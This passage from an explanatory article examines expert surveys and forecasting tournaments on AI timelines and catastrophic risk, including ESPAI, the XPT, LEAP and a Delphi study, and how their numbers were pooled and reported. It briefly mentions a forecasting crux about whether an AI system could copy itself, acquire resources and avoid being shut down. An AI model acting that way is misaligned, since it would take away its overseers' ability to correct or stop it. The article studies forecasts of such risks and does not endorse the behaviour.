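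Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so answers to the automation question may allow for wars or other disasters. Before answering the automation question, respondents estimate when AI will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about surgery in detail may well make them more cautious about automating everything. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignore the instruction and estimate when employers will actually use the machines.

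Curve fitting probably adds to the uncertainty. In 2023 the full automation date was 93 years away, but respondents given the fixed-years version were asked about no more than 50 years ahead. For many of them, the program must have extended the curve far beyond their answers.

If the two questions describe the same event, the 2023 survey supports both a forecast that AI will outperform people at everything by 2047 and a forecast that it won't do so until 2116. Most headlines use the earlier date. A fair summary would give both and treat the 69-year gap as a rough measure of how much a long-range forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

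### The probability of an extremely bad outcome

The survey's other famous number doesn't require fitting a curve, because respondents give a probability directly. The team tells them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asks "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity over the long run. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the last outcome was 5% in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same median for the 2016 survey.

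This 5% is conditional on HLMI, so someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist could give the same answer and still think the overall danger is tiny. The estimate also has no time limit. Human extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent could have had a permanent dictatorship in mind.

To find out what people meant, the 2023 survey also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions:

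| What might cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The answers resemble those to the five-outcome question, which suggests that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" were thinking of something close to extinction. But wording also seems to have affected the answers in the second row. Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction (people could also use AI they fully control to build a weapon), so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Yet both its mean and its median are higher. A specific story can make an event seem more likely than a general description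 does, and because each respondent saw only one version, nobody had a chance to notice the contradiction.

Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The group that was first shown the odds of some very unlikely events as examples gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. The effect on AI researchers would probably be smaller, since they are used to numbers, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

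News reports tend to drop all these details. In *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists see a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median answer, and the highest quarter of answers were at least about 19 percentage points above the lowest quarter. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but loses power. When the survey asked specifically about uncontrollable AI, the median was 10%.

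In the 2024 survey, the median for the first question in the table doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% through several surveys and then jump to 10% when a few more respondents answer 10% or higher. Across all three wordings in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If 49% had done so, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps still 5%, even though researchers' beliefs would have been almost the same.

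### Three ways to pool probabilities

AI Impacts publishes both means and medians for its extinction questions, but people usually quote the median. For HLMI, it averages respondents' probability curves, which amounts to using the mean. If people had quoted the mean for extinction too, the 2023 headline figure would have been 16% instead of 5%.

Different rules for combining answers can give very different results. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the mean is about 13% and the median is 5%.

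A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), turns the five forecasts into about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, about 0.036. Dividing this by one plus itself converts it back to a probability of about 3.5%.

The rules also react differently when one expert changes their mind:

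| Rule | Original forecasts | Highest rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer. One expert contributes 50 of the 66.1 percentage points in the sum, and a reader who sees only "13%" would not guess that four of the five experts gave lower numbers. The mean also hardly changes whether an expert answers 0.1% or 0.001%, although the second answer makes the catastrophe a hundred times less likely. But if exactly one of the five has the correct probability and you have no idea which, your probability should be the mean, 13%.

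The median would still be 5% if the top forecast were 99%, so readers who see only the median can miss a minority with good reasons to be alarmed. When a question has several possible outcomes, the medians also may not add up to 100%. In 2016 the median probabilities for the five outcomes of HLMI were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%, even though each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Each median is calculated separately, so the five together need not resemble any one respondent's forecast.

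The geometric mean of odds gives substantial weight to very low forecasts, as the last column of the table shows. It also handles new evidence consistently. If the five experts learn something that should double everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, whether the experts update before or after the pooling. With the mean, the order matters. If you double the odds of each forecast and then average, you get 19%, but if you average first and then double the odds, you get 23%.

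The drawback is that one extreme expert can dominate the result. Anyone who answers 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero and the pooled forecast 0%, whatever the others think. This would be a problem for ESPAI, because 36% of respondents in 2023 gave zero to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad ones or both. An analyst could replace each zero with a small number such as 0.1%, but the result would then depend on which number they picked.

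None of these rules is correct for every purpose. For a risk as serious as extinction, a single pooled number is probably less useful than the shares of researchers who gave at least a certain probability. Those shares don't depend on the choice of rule. Across the three wordings in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio.

### Did the worried researchers answer?

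Critics of ESPAI often point to the low response rate. Researchers who think talk of extinction is silly may have ignored the invitation, while those who worry about it replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, and who may therefore expect HLMI too soon.

Because the response rate was low, the survey's result could be far above or below the true share among everyone who received it. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among all recipients would be about 6% if every researcher who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, and about 91% if they all would have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but to narrow the range we need to know something about the people who didn't reply.

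Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with a predicted rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. ESPAI's response rate is therefore no worse than that of similar surveys, but its respondents may still not be typical, because any survey with a low response rate could be biased.

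Their other evidence is more useful. In the online discussion of the *2022 AI expert survey results*, one commenter acknowledged that there was no data on selection bias and saw no good way to measure it. Another suggested looking up basic facts about the people who had not replied, as researchers had done for a 2019 survey. The 2023 team did this for 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

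These differences matter only if the missing groups hold different views, and mostly they don't seem to. Respondents from industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction, and citations had no significant effect on HLMI dates. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. The clearest exception was researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia, who expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others and gave a median of 10% for extinction. More replies from Asia might therefore have made the HLMI dates slightly earlier and the extinction estimates slightly higher.

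The checks can't rule out that people of the same sex, region and career differ in how much they worry, and that the more worried ones are keener to answer. To address this, the team cites another question, in which only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists can't have made up most of the sample. But people who had thought more about the issue were somewhat more pessimistic. Those who had thought at least "a lot" about it gave a median of 9% for extinction, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. The paper is inconsistent about how strong this link is. One table has 71% of the more thoughtful group giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, while another gives the same group a median of 5%, and these can't both be right. As Grace and colleagues say, thinking about a danger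 may improve people's estimates of it, or people may think about it because they were already afraid.

The evidence makes a large bias unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. It also provides little information about researchers at the leading AI companies, a group many readers care about. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 survey thinks its sample probably contains too few of them because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. More reminders wouldn't fix this, since the shortage isn't caused by who chose to reply.

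### Vague scenarios and an interested funder

Another objection is that the questions about catastrophe are too vague to mean much. "Disempowerment" could cover anything from slavery to a comfortable life under machines that make all the decisions, and none of the questions specifies how the catastrophe would happen. The team's main reply is based on its three direct questions. If respondents had interpreted these very differently from one another, changing the cause and the time limit should have moved the results more than it did. This is a reasonable defence of the rough size of the number, but it doesn't help a government decide which catastrophe to prepare for.

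The milder questions are also vague. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Between 43% and 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals and about AI causing a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues had conceded, about the 2023 version, that the answers don't show whether people find a scenario especially likely or especially harmful. Someone could be more concerned about deepfakes because they are already here.

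Asking people directly about extinction may also make it seem more important to them than it normally is. Portfolio mentions a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. That result is compatible with half of AI researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, since a researcher can see such a chance and still worry more about other things from day to day. But the two results would leave readers with very different impressions of the field.

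A funder's interests could do the most harm in the choice of questions. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 survey, was already using forecasts of AI to guide its grants, and critics suspect that a survey with such a backer will tend to find that AI is dangerous. The team registered its planned analysis in advance, which limits its freedom to pick the method that gives the most alarming result, and it published the anonymised answers. Most of the questions also date from 2016, so nobody chose them to suit the mood of 2023. These precautions guard against bias in the calculations better than in the questions. A sceptic can recompute every date and probability from the published answers, but would need to run a new survey to learn how researchers would have answered different questions.

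## What changes when experts are asked repeatedly and can answer one another?

An ESPAI respondent usually answers in about a quarter of an hour, without hearing the other respondents' reasons. The next survey may have largely different respondents, so a change in the forecast date doesn't necessarily mean that experts changed their minds. To address these problems, some organisers let experts argue with one another before giving a final forecast, and others survey the same people repeatedly.

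| Project | When | Who took part | How participants learn what others think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | June to October 2022 | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | They debate in teams |
| Adversarial collaboration | 2023 | 22 people who disagreed about AI risk | They look together for the source of the disagreement |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | Roughly monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | They see the group's results after each survey |
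| Delphi study | Late 2025 | 272 experts | They read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds |

The team that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, and the institute went on to run the next two projects.

### Four months of argument

The XPT covered several threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and its experts came from all these fields. It had four stages:

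1. Each person made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and the members discussed their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, so that each group had to deal with the other's arguments.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and everyone gave a final forecast.

Participants could revise their numbers throughout and earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what other participants would say, which they could score immediately.

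At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that figure leaves out more than half of the participants.

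Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, and *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk*, the organisers' paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. This is odd if both sides were simply weighing evidence. An expert who learns that dozens of proven forecasters have heard the case for a 3% risk and still say 0.38% has some reason to lower their estimate, and the superforecasters have some reason to raise theirs.

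The organisers suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can prove them wrong for a long time. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't settle who was right about 2100. Someone who believes AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later.

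Another possibility was that the participants hadn't engaged with each other properly, since they had many subjects to cover besides AI. To test this, the organisers of the adversarial collaboration recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI, and asked them to find out why. The concerned camp were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The concerned camp's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

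The two camps' odds still differ by a factor of about 200, since 20% is odds of 0.25 and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need to see evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't.

Participants therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Each person estimated how likely an answer was and what they would then believe about the risk. For example, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 20% might think a test is equally likely to find a dangerous ability or not, and expect to move to 25% if it does and 15% if it doesn't. The test would matter to this person, but even the reassuring result would leave their estimate far above any sceptic's.

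One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's report on the project, estimates that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. So the camps disagreed mostly about the decades after 2030, and about how to reason when there are few precedents. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes.

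The two camps were much closer about the very long run. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned camp. This question covers milder outcomes than the one about 2100, so the figures aren't comparable, but they suggest that the sceptics don't think AI is harmless.

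Both projects suggest that an aggregator shouldn't expect experts to converge when they discuss their views with one another. The discussions helped rule out simple misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, which a survey could not have done. But the second project had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is.

### A standing panel

LEAP doesn't ask its members to persuade each other. It puts five or six new questions to the same panel about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how they chose the experts. They wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up lists for four groups:

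- **Computer scientists:** highly cited AI researchers of different ages, and authors of top-rated papers at the main conferences.
- **Economists:** leading economists generally, including members of the Clark Center's American panel, and specialists in the economics of AI.
- **Industry staff:** people who had worked on the most advanced models or for well-funded AI companies.
- **Policy specialists:** research staff at the institutions that lead the debate on AI policy.

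They added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invited experts recommend others. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 68 were economists, 76 came from industry and 119 came from policy.

This is a broader group than ESPAI's, but the response rate was no higher. Of the 4,013 people on the four lists, 280 took part, or about 7%. They also differed from the people invited. 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This made no meaningful difference to the main results, but it can't account for differences the team didn't measure, such as how worried people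 were before they joined.

Members get more time and information than ESPAI respondents. Each question comes with background data and rules for deciding the answer. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and received $167, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes and received $83. Accurate forecasts and the best written reasons also earn prizes. Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in the first three surveys. Even so, the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, and then by another 4%.

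Many questions ask for a range instead of a single number. In one, experts estimated what share of their working hours American workers would spend using generative AI in 2030. Each gave a middle estimate, a low one with a 25% chance that the truth would be lower, and a high one with a 25% chance that it would be higher. The median of the middle estimates was 18%.

These ranges let Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement between experts from the uncertainty each expert admits to. They fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions. The variance, a measure of spread, then has two parts:

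total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Suppose one expert expects 10% of working hours and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within their forecasts is 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, or half of the total variance.

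The real panel's split was almost the same as the example's. Across all the questions that allowed ranges, uncertainty within each person accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between people for 51%. In the example, proving one of the two experts right would reduce the standard deviation only from about 14 points to 10. Knowing which experts to trust would therefore help, but those experts would still be very unsure. The exact split depends on the curves the team fitted, especially at the extremes, where nobody gave an answer.

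In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them, though they expected slightly less progress. Superforecasters and experts disagreed more in the XPT, but most of LEAP's early questions were about measurable developments such as electricity use, robotaxi trips and test scores. The two groups seem to disagree much more about whether AI will kill people than about how fast it will improve.

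### The 23% chance that nobody forecast

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030: a useful assistant under slow progress, an effective collaborator under moderate progress, and a system that matches or surpasses the best people in most fields under rapid progress. The original report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. The institute used this as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

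In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed that the experts had forecast a share of votes rather than that probability. The survey had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might put the chance of victory at 90%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through the difference.

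Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, this expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert thinks 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

An expert who believed the chance was 23% should therefore have answered 36%. The calculation also works in reverse, and the same answer can come from very different beliefs:

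| Believed chance of rapid progress | Panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panel choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 23% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 33% | 60% | 5% | 23% |

The published 23% equals the experts' probability only in special cases, such as the one in the first row, where they trust the panel completely. The published figure could have been too high or too low.

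The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores by squared error, which rewards answering with the average share, 36%. If it had used absolute error, the expert in the second row would have done best to answer 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case. Hardly anyone would work this out during a survey whose scenarios alone took up several pages. According to titotal, one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. An unknown number may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report happened to describe their beliefs correctly.

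The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes, which anyone can count. It said a direct question about the scenarios might have no agreed answer to score, because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which one came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a forecast of the panel's opinion can be useful even from someone whose own opinion never changes. He also said that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

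Karger is right about the report as a whole. Its comparison with company heads, for instance, also relied on forecasts of jobs and mathematics. But the number was one of the few in the report about AI progress in general, and readers were likely to quote it on its own. titotal suggested asking members both how likely each scenario is, which would show what they believe, and what the panel will say, which could be scored. This would take each member a few more minutes, which seems reasonable.

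Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which Bouchard considered very unlikely by 2030. Respondents had to choose the closest match, so someone who expected almost no progress would have to pick "slow", the same answer as someone who expected a good deal of progress. The institute accepted that it should have made clear that the results showed which scenario respondents considered the closest match.

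Summaries can introduce their own problems. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on LEAP's fifth survey left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, because it supplied LEAP's superforecasters and the survey covered how soon AI would rival human forecasters.

### AGI by 2050, if it comes

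The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents when they expected AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

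The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The institute also asked in which year this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. For an expert who gives exactly the median answers, the overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, if it rises evenly between the dates the expert gave. Someone who thought AGI had just a 10% chance of arriving this century could also answer 2050 to the second question, and the headline would not show the difference.

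This wording avoids the earlier mistake because experts give a probability. But they are still estimating the probability that the panel will agree. An expert might believe that AGI will arrive in 2045 but that some colleagues will take another five years to accept that it has.

LEAP's date is also difficult to compare with ESPAI's. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey, in December 2024, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 (2047 in the 2023 survey). LEAP's experts gave a later date for what looks like an easier goal, since HLMI must also do physical tasks, and the condition makes the difference larger. The need for a majority to agree, or the different mix of people, may explain some of the difference. ESPAI's gap of several decades between automating tasks and automating occupations may also be relevant, since LEAP's definition is based on occupations.

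A standing panel is most useful when the same members answer a question again, because a change in who took part can't explain a shift in their answers, whereas it might in ESPAI. In mid-2025 and again in this survey, members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

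Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level, while the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Two separate samples would have shown the small rise, but not how many people had changed their minds or in which direction. The written reasons could help the institute find out what had persuaded those who did.

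Later surveys used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
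| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, although from a tiny base. The experts' estimates of the danger therefore depend heavily on the speed of progress. Calculating an overall risk would also require a forecast of how likely rapid progress is. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with rapid progress could differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

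The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits under the same conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow. The forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case. An expert can therefore expect rapid progress to make both mass death and much longer lives more likely without contradiction, which a single question about whether AI is good or bad would miss.

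### Twenty-four risks and a low bar for catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds. Before each new round, they see the group's earlier answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without knowing it. The method can clear up misunderstandings that look like disagreement, but experts may also move towards the group's view simply because others hold it.

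Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They started from 24 types of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies continued as they were, and again assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

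With business as usual, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The results for the five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
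| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic efforts, the first two fell to 12% and competition fell to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The study did not define pragmatic efforts, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict licensing law.

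The experts also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed most on extreme ratings. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

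The probabilities of catastrophe are less startling given how broad the definition is. Harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, each death is equivalent to $100,000, whereas American regulators typically value preventing one at more than $10 million.

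A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and cybercrime losses can easily reach that level. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even with slow AI progress. At that rate, losses from 2026 to 2030 would total about $170 billion. If AI were behind three-fifths of this, and an expert added up the losses over the five years, AI-assisted fraud in one country would count as a catastrophe even if no one died.

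Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their scale may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify. The study therefore can't show how much of the 21.5% comes from mass death and how much from expensive accidents, so it would be wrong to report that experts see a one in five chance of AI killing a million people by 2030.

The risks also should not be combined into an overall probability, because they overlap. A single AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but that calculation does not hold for overlapping risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, and they did not ask for the overall probability.

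LEAP came closer to asking for it, with a similar financial threshold. In the survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event occurred, they gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi experts' figure for dangerous capabilities alone, although LEAP's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times lower. But LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi experts could count intangible harms and perhaps losses that built up gradually. The Delphi figures are also means, while LEAP's are medians.

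Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts that put the chance of deaths on the scale of the XPT's catastrophes, about 800 million people, at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. An expert could, without contradiction, give an answer in that range and a 20% chance of "catastrophic" harm in the Delphi study.

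## Whose forecasts about AI have proved accurate, and whom should such a body ask?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, so the best evidence about who forecasts AI well comes from questions with earlier deadlines. The XPT asked 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on those 38 in a September 2025 report, which it summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

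Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall in the tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

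However, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. For a body that publishes medians, these results support pooling forecasts, but extending a trend takes much less work than a four-month tournament.

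### Both groups expected too little of AI

The groups were similarly accurate overall but differed on AI. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
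| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50%, who would have scored 0.25.

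If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. This figure comes from dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved over the same three years, and anyone who underestimated that would have missed all of them. If they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1. That is a reason to give experts somewhat more weight on AI progress, but not much more.

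Another reason for caution is that the experts may have won the AI questions through optimism about technology as much as through knowledge. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real figure was $7.50.

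In a newer survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

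The median expert in the same survey expected the horizon to reach 8 hours in 2030. Experts thus expected the horizon to grow 2.3-fold in about eight months, then take around four years to grow by nearly the same factor again. This looks like the caution that led forecasters to underestimate progress on the XPT's AI questions, though the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes another failure, in which top forecasters, human and machine, gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The article discusses two explanations for such misses. One is that AI abilities rise together, so the misses since 2022 amount to one large miss, which even a good forecaster will sometimes make. The other is that the usual winning method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how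 often something has happened before and adjust slightly, whereas the people who did best on AI reasoned from the big idea that more computing power makes models more capable.

An aggregator should leave its forecasts alone if the misses were one piece of bad luck, but if the method is at fault, its dates for AI are probably still too late. There have been too few independent tests to tell which explanation is right, so an aggregator would do better to publish its past misses next to its dates than to quietly move the dates earlier. LEAP may eventually show which of its members forecast AI best, but the institute does not appear to have published a ranking.

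### What a good record on test scores is worth

The institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy over three years therefore gives a reader little basis for choosing among the participants' estimates for 2100.

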